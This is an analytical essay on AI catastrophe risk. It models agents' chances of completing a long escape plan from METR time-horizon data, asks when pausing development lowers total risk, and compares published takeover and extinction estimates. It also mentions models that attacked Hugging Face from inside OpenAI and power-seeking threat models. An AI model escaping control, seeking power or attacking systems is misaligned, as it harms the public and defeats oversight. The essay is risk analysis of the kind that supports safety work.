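Other models also point to a more gradual curve. In February 2026 Ord dropped the constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after another analyst refit the data with a stretched exponential and found exponents significantly below 1 for every AI model. The exponents clustered around 0.6, which would give the 100-hour plan a 12 percent chance of success with a 16-hour horizon and 55 percent with a 128-hour one. For humans the exponent was about 0.37. But METR's log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the stretched exponential, and the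 two differ widely at the extremes, including by a factor of 20 on the length of task that an agent would complete 99 percent of the time.

### A soft curve can hide sharp thresholds

Ord interpreted the low exponents to mean that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. If so, an agent that survived the early stages of an escape would have a good chance of finishing it. But the curve can't establish this, because it compares different tasks rather than following an agent through one.

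Suppose half of all tasks are hard for an agent, with a half-life of 1 hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. The failure rate is constant within each task. The agent succeeds at 45 percent of 4-hour tasks and 36 percent of 8-hour tasks. Someone who reads these results as stages of one long task would think the agent has a 55 percent chance of failing in the first 4 hours and, if it gets through them, only a 21 percent chance of failing in the next 4. The risk seems to fall because nearly all the tasks the agent is still working on after 4 hours are easy ones.

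Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of constant failure rates can produce any stretched exponential with an exponent of 1 or less. The gradual curve in the table could therefore be an average over plans that each have a sharper threshold. At a 16-hour horizon, the average success rate of 19 percent might mean that every 100-hour plan works about one time in five, or that about a fifth of them nearly always work and the rest nearly always fail.

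Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish these possibilities. Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian found that an AI's runs at a given task all succeeded or all failed in 83 percent of cases, compared with the roughly 60 percent that independent runs would produce. This suggests that tasks differ a lot in ways that the time humans take doesn't capture, and that for many tasks an AI either has the required ability or lacks it.

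Zhao tests whether the failure rate is constant within each task by finding how long a task must be for a single run to succeed as often as two runs both succeed at the original task. If the rate is constant, the longer task is twice as long as the original. It is more than twice as long if the rate falls during a task, and less if the rate rises. For frontier models, it was typically about 1.3 times as long in METR's older data and 1.4 times in the newer data. The failure rate may therefore rise within tasks, perhaps because errors compound. Alternatively, difficulty for AI may grow faster than the time humans need.

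Under either explanation, the threshold for a particular plan would be sharper than under a constant failure rate. The newer data correspond to an exponent of about 2 within each task. If better models stretch the time scale of every task equally, a plan with a 1.3 percent chance of success would have a 34 percent chance after the horizon doubles once and a 76 percent chance after it doubles twice.

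The test needs stronger evidence. It relies on assumptions that can't be checked against METR's data, such as independence between runs once task difficulty is fixed. When Zhao limited the newer data to tasks that humans had been timed on, the results for all ten frontier models were compatible with a constant rate. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its author acknowledges that AI assistants did much of the derivation. The paper makes a stronger case for its negative result, that a horizon curve alone can't show that long plans get safer for the agent as they proceed.

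### Why average forecasts look smooth

The same averaging affects forecasts of catastrophe. Suppose a lasting hazard of 2 percent a month switches on at some unknown horizon between 16 and about 1,000 hours, which is a range of six doublings, and it is equally likely to do so during any of them. The average forecast is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\lambda(c)] = b\,G(c),$$

where $b$ is 2 percent and $G(c)$ is the probability that the threshold lies at or below $c$. It rises by a third of a percentage point with each doubling. But in every possible world the hazard rate goes directly from zero to 2 percent. The smooth line describes the forecaster's uncertainty, so it isn't a reason to expect a gradual increase in accidents before the danger becomes serious.

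Forecasts can also fall while the danger stays the same. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that models have already passed this threshold, which makes the average hazard rate 1 percent a month. If capability stands still and three years pass without a catastrophe, the forecaster should lower the chance that models have passed it to about 33 percent, and the average rate to about 0.65 percent a month. This is a sensible response to the evidence, but if models have in fact passed the threshold, the rate is still 2 percent a month.

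A developer deciding how far to scale needs to consider the whole range of possible thresholds, because an average hazard rate of 1 percent a month could mean a steady 1 percent or an even chance of zero and 2 percent. Both give a 1 percent probability of catastrophe over one month, but over ten years the steady rate gives 70 percent and the even chance gives about 45 percent. In the second case, a test that located the threshold would be very valuable, because it could show whether the developer faces a ten-year probability of zero or 91 percent.

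### Developers' thresholds

The capability thresholds in AI companies' policies trigger safeguards, but no one has measured a jump in the hazard rate at them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, has two such thresholds, High and Critical. In the 2025 version, a model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds cover help with chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 applies only to novel ones. Anthropic also has thresholds for AI research, including one that is reached when AI lets the company make two years of progress in one year.

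OpenAI has assigned models to both of its cybersecurity capability levels, High and Critical. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (OpenAI, February 2026) describes that model as the first launch the company treated as High, as a precaution. In August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra would reach Critical (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). On 1 September it designated Astra its first Critical model (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, September 2026).

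When a company announces that a model has crossed a threshold depends on how certain the company wants to be, as well as on what the model can do. A company that acts when it can no longer rule out a level will announce a crossing earlier than one that waits for proof. So the move from High to Critical in about seven months doesn't show that the danger jumped twice.

Anthropic reached the opposite judgement on CB-2. *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) says that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concludes that the model hadn't crossed the threshold. These can both be true, since a model could help skilled attackers considerably without enabling them to make novel weapons. But the danger had clearly increased before the model reached CB-2, so the hazard doesn't begin only at that threshold.

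Anthropic also judged that it hadn't reached its threshold for AI research, but that judgment depends heavily on measurement. METR later estimated that the pace had doubled. If AI caused 80 percent of that increase, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one, slightly below the threshold. METR's plausible range extends well above and below the threshold, so the same evidence could support either judgment.

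The hazard rate can even fall when a model crosses a company's threshold. Suppose the rate would double every year without new safeguards, and crossing the threshold prompts the company to add safeguards that cut it to a quarter. The rate then takes two years to return to its previous level. The safeguards have this effect only if they apply wherever the model runs. The models that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI without the protections that customers get, so safeguards on the public version would not have stopped them.

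## When slowing down lowers total risk and when it raises it

A hazard rate that rises with capability is not by itself a reason to slow down. Suppose developers spend a year at each of three levels of capability, with hazard rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 2 percent a month, and the danger ends after the third. The cumulative hazard is 12 × (0.001 + 0.005 + 0.02) = 0.312, which gives a 27 percent probability of catastrophe. If developers go half as fast, they spend two years at each level and the probability rises to 46 percent, while going twice as fast lowers it to 14 percent.

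After two years, the cumulative risk is 2.4 percent on the slower path and 6.9 percent on the original path, because developers on the slower path have only just finished with the first level. But when the two paths are compared at the same level of capability, the slower one has the higher cumulative risk. Going slowly is safer overall only if something besides capability improves in the extra time.

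### Hazard divided by speed

Trammell and Aschenbrenner proved a general version of this. They assume that the hazard rate $\lambda$ depends only on $A$, the level of technology in the world as a whole. If technology advances at speed $\dot A$, it takes a time $dt = dA/\dot A$ to advance by $dA$. The cumulative hazard over all time is therefore

$$H = \int_0^\infty \lambda(A_t)\,dt = \int_{A_0}^\infty \frac{\lambda(A)}{\dot A}\,dA.$$

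Each level of technology adds to $H$ its hazard rate divided by the speed at which the world passes through that level. If $H$ is finite, any acceleration lowers it. If $H$ is infinite, catastrophe is certain. A temporary acceleration doesn't change that, but a permanent one might make $H$ finite. Either way, acceleration can't raise the probability that a catastrophe ever happens, even if the hazard rate is climbing at the time.

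Acceleration here means reaching every later level of technology sooner. A brief jump to more dangerous technology, followed by a return to the old schedule, can add risk. A permanent halt makes catastrophe certain, because the hazard rate stays above zero forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to the technology of 1924. The hazard rate might be lower than today's, but people would live through the twentieth-century nuclear standoffs again.

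The probability that a catastrophe ever happens includes risks in the very distant future, though. If development stopped and the hazard rate stayed at 0.01 percent a year, the expected wait for a catastrophe would be 10,000 years. Someone who cares mainly about the next few generations could reasonably prefer stopping to a faster path with a sizeable risk this century. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration can shorten civilisation's life expectancy when catastrophe is certain in the long run.

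The theorem also requires everything that affects the hazard to speed up together. It doesn't cover speeding up vaccines while holding back pathogen engineering, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner think may well lower the risk more than any change in overall speed. Growth in AI compute is also selective, since it speeds up AI without obviously speeding up legislatures or the training of safety researchers. Slowing only AI would be selective too, so the theorem can't show that it would raise the risk.

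### When safety improves with time

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which faster technology is fatal. Suppose the hazard rate is technology multiplied by a safety factor that improves with the calendar, regardless of how fast technology moves:

$$\lambda = A_t\,(1+t)^{-2}, \qquad A_t = (1+t)^k.$$

The exponent $k$ sets how fast technology grows. The cumulative hazard is the integral of $(1+t)^{k-2}$, which equals $1/(1-k)$ if $k$ is below 1 and is infinite otherwise.

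| Growth of technology, $k$ | Cumulative hazard | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 13.5% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 or more | infinite | 0 |

Here a halt is the safest of these paths. The safety factor keeps improving while technology stands still, so catastrophe isn't certain. A hazard rate that falls every year doesn't guarantee survival, though. At $k = 1.5$ it falls too slowly for the total hazard to be finite.

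The two results differ because they make different assumptions about what safety depends on. If protection comes only from technological progress, slowing down postpones the protection along with the danger. If it comes from work that continues regardless, slowing down gives that work more time before each dangerous level arrives. Most arguments about pausing AI depend on which assumption is closer to the truth.

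### Is the danger temporary?

Acceleration lowers total risk only if the hazard rate eventually falls far enough for $H$ to be finite. The danger would then be temporary, a stage the astronomer Carl Sagan called the "time of perils". The philosopher Thorstad objected in 2022 that people had mostly asserted this idea with little defence, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that their theorem is no reason to believe it. If technology has made the world more dangerous so far, it could be naive to hope that this trend will reverse.

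Their reason for expecting one is the hump-shaped risk curve. They imagine a planner who keeps a fraction $x$ of what society could consume and gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning risky production methods or paying for pandemic detection. Consumption is $C = Ax$, and the hazard rate is

$$\lambda = \bar\lambda\,A^{\alpha}x^{\beta}, \qquad \beta > \alpha > 0,\ \beta > 1.$$

Better technology raises the hazard if $x$ stays the same. But because $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the hazard would fall if a society held its consumption constant and spent all further gains on safety. Early on, the planner gives up no consumption for safety, and the hazard rises with technology. Later, people are rich enough to value staying alive more than a little extra consumption, so the planner cuts $x$ and the hazard falls.

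The hazard rate can fall fast enough for long-term survival only if $\gamma$, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is greater than 1. At exactly 1, the hazard rate falls in proportion to $1/t$, and its sum over time is still infinite. In the simulation, $\gamma$ is 1.5, technology grows by 2 percent a year and today's hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year. The hazard rate peaks in about 25 years, and the chance of long-term survival is about 65 percent. An acceleration worth ten years of progress adds only 0.7 percentage points to that chance. After the peak, the hazard rate declines slowly, at a pace approaching 0.4 percent a year, so more than nine tenths of the remaining risk comes after the peak.

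Under such a planner, slow growth can be fatal. With the simulation's values, if technology grew as a power of time, $t^k$, survival would be possible only if $k$ were greater than 5, whereas in the counterexample $k$ had to be less than 1. The thresholds differ because growth itself funds safety in the planner's world.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper grew out of a 2019 draft by Aschenbrenner alone, which distinguished cases in which risk falls, rises or rises very rapidly as the economy grows. Thorstad criticised the model in an earlier draft, and the two economists believe the current version withstands his criticism. The model does provide an argument for the time of perils, which critics had said was missing. But the argument assumes a planner who responds well to risk, and the two economists cite Shulman and Thornley, who argue that actual policy on existential risk is far from optimal.

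It also needs $\beta > \alpha$, meaning that money can buy safety faster than technology creates danger. That seems reasonable for pandemics, where governments know roughly what to buy, but it is much less clear for AI systems whose goals nobody knows how to control. The simulated planner also responds to growing wealth over decades, whereas some forecasters expect the most dangerous stage of AI development to last a year or two.

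### Danger from each new step

The hazard considered so far is a state hazard, which comes from technology that already exists. A step hazard, such as an unknown tipping point, comes from the advance itself, so the effect of slowing down depends on how the danger of each advance changes with speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rate vary with the speed of progress as $\dot A^{\zeta}$. Dividing by speed, as before, gives a hazard per unit of progress proportional to $\dot A^{\zeta-1}$. If $\zeta$ is 1, speed doesn't change the danger of each advance. Doubling the speed makes each advance 41 percent more dangerous if $\zeta$ is 1.5, and 29 percent less dangerous if it is 0.5.

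The case for speed is stronger again under optimal policy. Once the planner has started paying for safety, a brief acceleration lowers risk as long as $\zeta < 1 + \beta/(\gamma - 1)$, an upper limit of 5 with the simulation's values. The planner responds to faster experimentation with more precautions, and in the model each precaution protects against every experiment under way. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of sewage monitoring, which can catch a leaked pathogen from any number of laboratories. Safety equipment doesn't work this way, because every laboratory needs its own. They warn that their model isn't a thorough study of step hazard, and an AI company that has to test each new model separately is more like the laboratories that each need their own equipment.

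Real technologies probably carry both state and step hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write in the abstract of the December 2025 revision of their paper that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, they add that if step hazard rises more than proportionally with speed, the safest rate is finite but still above zero as long as there is any state hazard.

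2PM takes this to mean that people should outrun risk instead of waiting, which doesn't follow. Suppose that at today's speed the cumulative state hazard is 0.1 and the cumulative step hazard is 0.4, and that $\zeta$ is 2. At $v$ times today's speed the total is

$$H = \frac{0.1}{v} + 0.4\,v.$$

The cumulative hazard is 0.5 at today's speed, falls to a minimum of 0.4 at half that speed, returns to 0.5 at a quarter, and grows without limit as progress approaches a halt. In this example, both halting completely and going faster would raise the risk, while halving the speed would lower the probability of catastrophe from 39 to 33 percent. Knowing that the safest speed is above zero doesn't tell us whether it is above or below the current one.

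### A model in which safety research continues during a pause

None of this accounts for people learning how to make a technology safe while it isn't advancing. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, focuses on this learning. His four-equation model covers the takeoff period, from AI that fully automates coding ($F = 0$) to AI that beats top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks ($F = 1$).

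Compute grows whatever the developer does:

$$K = K_0\,e^{Gt}.$$

It doubles every six months in the model's main scenario, so it grows eightfold over an 18-month takeoff.

Capability then grows at the rate

$$\dot F = \phi(F)\,(xK)^{1/2},$$

where $x$ is the share of compute that goes to capability research. Quadrupling that compute doubles the speed of research. The factor $\phi(F)$ rises tenfold over the takeoff because the developer's own models help with the work. Together with the growth in compute, this makes research 28 times as fast at the end as at the start. Capability takes 15.1 months to cover the first half of its range and only 2.9 to cover the second.

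Safety knowledge $S$ grows at the rate

$$\dot S = \sigma\,y(s),$$

where $\sigma$ is the yield of safety research and $y$ depends on $s$, the share of compute that safety research gets. At the usual share of 5 percent, $y$ is 1. With no dedicated compute it is 0.5, because a developer also learns from studying the models it already runs. With all the compute it is only about 2.7, because returns diminish.

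Finally, the hazard rate is

$$\lambda = \big[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F\big]\,e^{-S}.$$

The first term in brackets is the state hazard and the second is the step hazard. Knowledge reduces both by the same proportion, and each increase of $\ln 2$ (about 0.69) in $S$ halves them. Like the safety factor in the counterexample, the last factor improves with time even if capability doesn't.

A companion paper by Gan, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), describes the resulting trade-off. Slower capability research gives knowledge more time to grow before each level arrives, but it also prolongs exposure to the state hazard at each level.

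### What a month's pause is worth

Suppose the developer stops advancing for a month and then continues exactly as before, one month late. Three quantities determine whether that helps:

- $A$, the cumulative hazard still ahead. (This is a different $A$ from the level of technology above.)
- $m$, the safety knowledge gained during the month.
- $w$, the hazard of a month spent waiting, which is all state hazard.

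For a short pause, the new knowledge removes a fraction $m$ of everything ahead, which saves $mA$. Waiting costs $w$. The net saving in cumulative hazard per month is therefore

$$mA - w.$$

In the main scenario, full speed carries a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, a figure from the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project. The hazard ahead at the start is therefore 1.386. Gan sets the yield at 0.086 a month, so a month of research at the usual share removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. The models at the start are not very dangerous, and waiting costs only about 0.002. A month is worth

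$$0.086 \times 1.386 - 0.002 = 0.117.$$

One month's pause at the start would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 percent. Later pauses are worth less, as the model's formulas show:

| Month of takeoff | Hazard ahead, $A$ | Saved by learning, $mA$ | Cost of waiting, $w$ | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.386 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 12 | 1.23 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
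| 15.9 | 0.94 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 17 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.18 | −0.13 |

Pausing lowers total risk until month 15.9 of 18 and raises it afterward. By then the existing model is dangerous enough that waiting adds considerable risk, and less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. If the developer moves its research compute to safety during the pause, it learns 2.16 times as fast as usual, and pausing lowers total risk until month 16.7. If it gives all its compute to customers, it learns at half the usual speed, and pausing lowers total risk only until month 14.8.

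These dates are a serious problem for anyone who plans to pause only once the danger is clear. In the scenario, the hazard rate is under half a percent a month at the start and about 16 percent a month when pausing stops being worthwhile. Most of the danger falls in the last few months, so a developer that waited for clear signs could easily wait too long.

### A year's pause and when to take it

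A 12-month pause at the start, with research compute moved to safety, adds about 2.2 to $S$. This cuts the later hazard from 1.386 to about 0.15, while the pause itself adds 0.01, so the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 15 percent.

That result depends on what the developer does afterwards. Its compute has quadrupled during the year, and Gan assumes the developer returns to its original pace, which now takes an eighth of its compute instead of half. In another version, the developer starts the pause at month 1.5 and later puts half its compute back into capability research. It then advances faster than it would have, and the risk is 20 percent.

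The best date for the pause depends on two further assumptions. Safety research may become more productive as models improve, because researchers can use the models or study the systems that actually matter. Knowledge may also transfer badly, so that methods developed on today's models work less well on later ones. Gan compares four cases:

| Yield of safety research by the end | Knowledge from the start still useful at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
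|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

If knowledge lasts, better research later doesn't justify delaying a pause. An immediate pause already removes nearly 90 percent of the later hazard, so more productive research can't add much, and the hazard during the wait goes unreduced. If half the knowledge fades, more hazard is left to remove, and waiting for better research is worthwhile. But waiting improves the result by only three percentage points, so the effect of a pause depends far more on how much knowledge lasts than on when the pause starts. If half the knowledge fades and takeoff lasts 36 months, the best date to pause moves to month 26.1 and the gain from waiting is about six points.

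In the model, if any pause from a given date lowers the total hazard, the longest available pause lowers it most, because waiting becomes safer as knowledge grows. The model leaves out the cost to customers and how rivals would respond.

If safety research achieves nothing and compute stays fixed, a pause only adds waiting time. But if compute keeps growing, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 points even without useful safety research, because the developer resumes with more compute and passes through the most dangerous levels faster. This helps only because the model makes step hazard proportional to speed. If step hazard rises more steeply than that, catching up could add risk, which is the usual worry about a "compute overhang", a stock of unused compute that makes progress very fast when a pause ends. A lasting limit on research doesn't lead to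 this catch-up. With useless safety research, cutting the research share of compute from 50 to 7.7 percent stretches the takeoff to 30 months and raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 points.

The inputs to Gan's working paper are judgements and assumptions, not estimates. The 75 percent and the 18 months are judgements by the AI Futures Project. Gan assumed that state and step hazard are equal at full speed and that three quarters of the hazard falls in the second half of the capability range. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the draft, and he takes responsibility for the result.

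The most important assumption is the yield of safety research. The AI Futures Project judged that strict regulation would cut the risk to about 40 percent. Gan treated this regime as a 12-month pause at the usual safety share and chose the yield that reproduces the 40 percent. The numbers therefore aren't independent evidence that a pause works, because they rest on a judgement that delay would help. The model is better evidence about structure, such as why a pause late in the takeoff can backfire.

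### What other models assume

Economists who weigh AI's benefits against its dangers disagree about what the hazard depends on. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. According to Trammell and Aschenbrenner, each proportional increase in technology in his model is like a round of Russian roulette, equally dangerous however quickly it comes. This assumption is pure step hazard with $\zeta = 1$. Speed then has no effect on the risk incurred in reaching a given level of technology, and the important decision is where to stop. If extra consumption loses value quickly enough ($\gamma > 1$), the best choice is to stop at a finite level.

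Conclusions about pauses in models like this can be fragile. TomHoulden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024), a post that summarises and extends Jones's paper, included a table of optimal pauses. In August 2025 he reported that an error had made his code return local rather than global optima. The corrected results show that some pause is optimal in cases where the original table had missed it.

Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a scenario in which nobody reduces the danger from transformative AI and the hazard rate grows with consumption. In one version, the hazard rate is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so exponential growth in consumption raises it by the same amount each year. They conclude that faster growth raises the hazard rate, which seems to contradict Trammell and Aschenbrenner.

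But the two results are compatible, because one compares economies at the same date and the other compares them at the same level of consumption. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.001 a year times the logarithm of consumption, which starts at 1. Over 50 years, the cumulative hazard is about 0.06 if consumption grows by 5 percent a year and 0.125 if it grows by 10 percent. But the faster economy becomes twelve times as rich in 25 years, with a cumulative hazard of about 0.03. The slower economy takes 50 years to get equally rich and accumulates twice as much hazard. In this example the hazard rate never falls, so catastrophe is eventually certain at either growth rate.

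*The Economics of p(doom)* also considers a hazard rate that approaches a ceiling as consumption grows. If $\gamma$ is above 1, the paper's planner accepts very little risk of extinction, however much AI would speed up economic growth, because each further increase in wealth is worth less while extinction destroys everything. The same willingness to pay that leads to a falling risk curve in one model therefore makes the planner in another reluctant to develop dangerous AI.

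Damon Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) and Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) are closer to Gan's approach. As Gan describes them, both weigh the safety gained during a delay against the danger faced while waiting. Bostrom also allows for several phases, in which a later pause can be worth more than an earlier one. He lists a compute overhang among the ways a pause could backfire.

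### What decides the sign

A short pause lowers the total hazard if $mA$ is greater than $w$, which is the same as

$$m > \frac{w}{A}.$$

A pause is worthwhile only if a month of safety research removes a larger share of the remaining hazard than a month of waiting adds. Because this compares proportions, the overall size of the hazard doesn't matter. Someone who thinks every hazard in Gan's scenario is ten times too high should still agree about when a pause is worthwhile, if they accept the scenario's assumptions about how much safety research reduces the hazard and how the hazard grows.

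The strong case for an early pause relies on the danger being concentrated near the end of the scenario. At the start, the required yield, $w/A$, is only 0.17 percent a month, so a pause would lower total risk even if safety research were 50 times less productive than Gan assumes. The required yield rises to 1.4 percent a month by month 12 and 28 percent by month 17. If the hazard rate were constant over the 18 months, with half of it state hazard, the required yield at the start would be 2.8 percent a month.

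Gan assumes that the current model's underlying danger stays fixed during a pause. If wider use makes that model more dangerous, the pause has to bring more learning or come with limits on deployment to lower total risk. A pause by one developer also does little to reduce the hazard from others that continue.

Dangers from outside AI add to the cost of waiting. Besides standing risks such as asteroids, they include step risks from other technologies, as *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* points out. If advanced AI would end those dangers, their monthly hazard $b$ belongs on the same side as $w$:

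$$m > \frac{w + b}{A}.$$

Now the size of the AI hazard does matter. If the outside hazard is Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 0.1 percent a year, or about 0.008 percent a month, it raises the required yield by less than 0.01 percentage points a month when AI carries a 75 percent risk, and by about 0.8 points when AI carries a 1 percent risk. People who think AI is fairly safe and the rest of the world is dangerous therefore need much more productive safety research to justify a delay.

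The productivity of safety research, $m$, is the least certain quantity in the condition. Gan points out that nobody has measured it in units of hazard. If most of the danger comes late, an early pause needs only a small gain from safety research each month to lower total risk, but that gain has to be real and carry over to models that nobody has built yet.

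## How large the hazard is thought to be, and on what evidence

Estimates of the danger from AI usually give a probability over a period of years, so comparing them as hazard rates takes a conversion. If the probability is $P$ and the period lasts $n$ months, the average monthly hazard rate is

$$\bar\lambda = \frac{-\ln(1-P)}{n}.$$

The 75 percent figure used in Gan's pause model comes from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026). It is the chance of an irreversible AI takeover during an 18-month takeoff at full speed, so the average hazard rate is 1.386/18 = 0.077, or 7.7 percent a month. The forecasters offered it "for the sake of example" and said they were highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. The 18 months begin when AI fully automates coding, for which the team's median dates ranged from 2027 to 2030, so the figure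 doesn't estimate today's hazard.

Paul Christiano co-invented a standard method of training chatbots on human feedback and later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. These estimates take everything into account, including the chance that someone slows AI development. The three-year figure works out to an average of 0.45 percent a month. Together, the two figures imply that the average monthly hazard rises from 0.34 percent in the first year to 0.51 percent in the next two.

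Other estimates cover longer periods or different events. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*. In December 2024, Geoffrey Hinton estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction from AI within thirty years, according to La Nouvelle Tribune (2026). In 2022, Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong track records, estimated a 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100.

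In late 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median estimate was a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within 100 years. In February 2026, 59 specialists in AI safety and existential risk gave a median estimate of a 25 percent chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters, who have excellent records on shorter-term questions.

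| Who and when | Event and period | Probability | Average hazard per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Takeover in an 18-month full-speed takeoff | 75% | 7.7% |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control, three years | 15% | 0.45% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Extinction, ten years | over 10% | over 0.09% |
| Hinton, 2024 | Extinction, thirty years | 10–20% | 0.03–0.06% |
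| Samotsvety, 2022 | Takeover by 2100 | 25% | 0.03% |
| Safety specialists, 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 0.03% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment, 100 years | 5% | 0.004% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.003% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.0004% |

### Different questions and real disagreement

The highest rate in the table is almost 20,000 times the lowest, but much of that difference comes from averaging over different periods. For example, the AI Futures Project's rate and Samotsvety's differ by a factor of about 250. Samotsvety's 25 percent covers 78 years, and spreading it evenly over them is only a convention. If the whole danger fell within an 18-month takeoff at some unknown date, Samotsvety's rate would be 1.6 percent a month during the takeoff, and the two rates would differ by a factor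 of only five.

The 75 percent figure also assumes that nobody slows down. The AI Futures Project's figure of about 40 percent under strict regulation works out to 2.8 percent a month over 18 months, which is less than twice Samotsvety's concentrated rate. So the two groups' estimates are fairly close when they describe similar periods and policies, even though they look very different at first. They aren't independent, though, because the forecaster Eli Lifland worked with both groups.

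The AI Futures Project converts the 40 percent total risk into roughly 1 percent a month for each of three companies, which holds if the takeoff still lasts 18 months. If regulation extended the takeoff to 30 months, the same total risk would be less than 0.6 percent a month per company.

Adjustments like these don't explain the estimates at the bottom of the table. The superforecasters and the AI experts were asked about the same event and date, and the experts' median was eight times as high. The gap between the superforecasters and the safety specialists also remains after allowing for extinction being a narrower event than takeover. If one takeover in four led to extinction, a 25 percent chance of takeover would mean about a 6 percent chance of extinction, still 16 times the superforecasters' figure.

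*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* points out that the two groups in the tournament still disagreed after discussing the question, even though they agreed on many quantitative predictions about AI. The superforecasters seem to have been more generally distrustful of long, abstract arguments for catastrophe. It's hard to say which group deserves more weight. People who think AI is safe seldom make a career of AI safety, so surveys of specialists lean towards worry. But superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved soon enough to be scored, and that skill may not carry over to forecasts about 2100.

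One person's estimate can also depend on the conditions assumed. In three lectures in Toronto in November 2026, published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano said there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. He compared the odds to a coin flip if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He didn't expect them to go that fast, so he hoped the real probability was much lower, but he still called it exceptionally high and gave no number for it.

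The estimates of 15 and 50 percent, made two months apart, are not directly comparable, because the first allowed for a slowdown and the second assumed there would be none. The 50 percent estimate also came without an explicit period. It would average 1.9 percent a month over three years, or 3.9 percent a month over 18 months.

Christiano seems to have become more worried about speed. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he raised his probability of a sustained acceleration in AI progress from 50 percent to about two thirds between September and November, though he had little confidence in the evidence. On a podcast that November, the host Dwarkesh Patel summarised his view as a one in three chance that, without any slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government would exist within a year (quoted in Zvi's *On Dwarkesh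 Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, 2026). This is an estimate of capability, and a system able to overthrow a government might not try to.

### Multiplying premises

Christiano said in his lecture that he had neither a quantitative model nor a reference class of similar events, and that any number was someone's subjective opinion. Small changes in a question's wording can also change such opinions. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers about catastrophe from AI in general and others about catastrophe from humans' inability to control it. The median answer was 5 percent for the general question and 10 percent for the narrower one, although the narrower event can't be more likely.

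Carlsmith tried to make his reasoning easier to inspect by breaking it into steps. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he first circulated in 2021, he gave six premises about the world by 2070. Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Developers can feasibly build AI that plans, understands its strategic position and outperforms people at important tasks | 65% |
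| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Building it so that it doesn't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building a version that does but still looks attractive | 40% |
| Some systems do seek power in such ways, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

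"Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?" by Joe Carlsmith multiplies the conditional probabilities of six premises and puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 percent, or roughly 0.009 percent a month. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 percent.

The product doubles if each of the first five probabilities rises by only 15 percent of its value, for example from 40 to 46 percent. Someone who now treats the first two premises as certain and leaves the other probabilities unchanged gets 9.9 percent.

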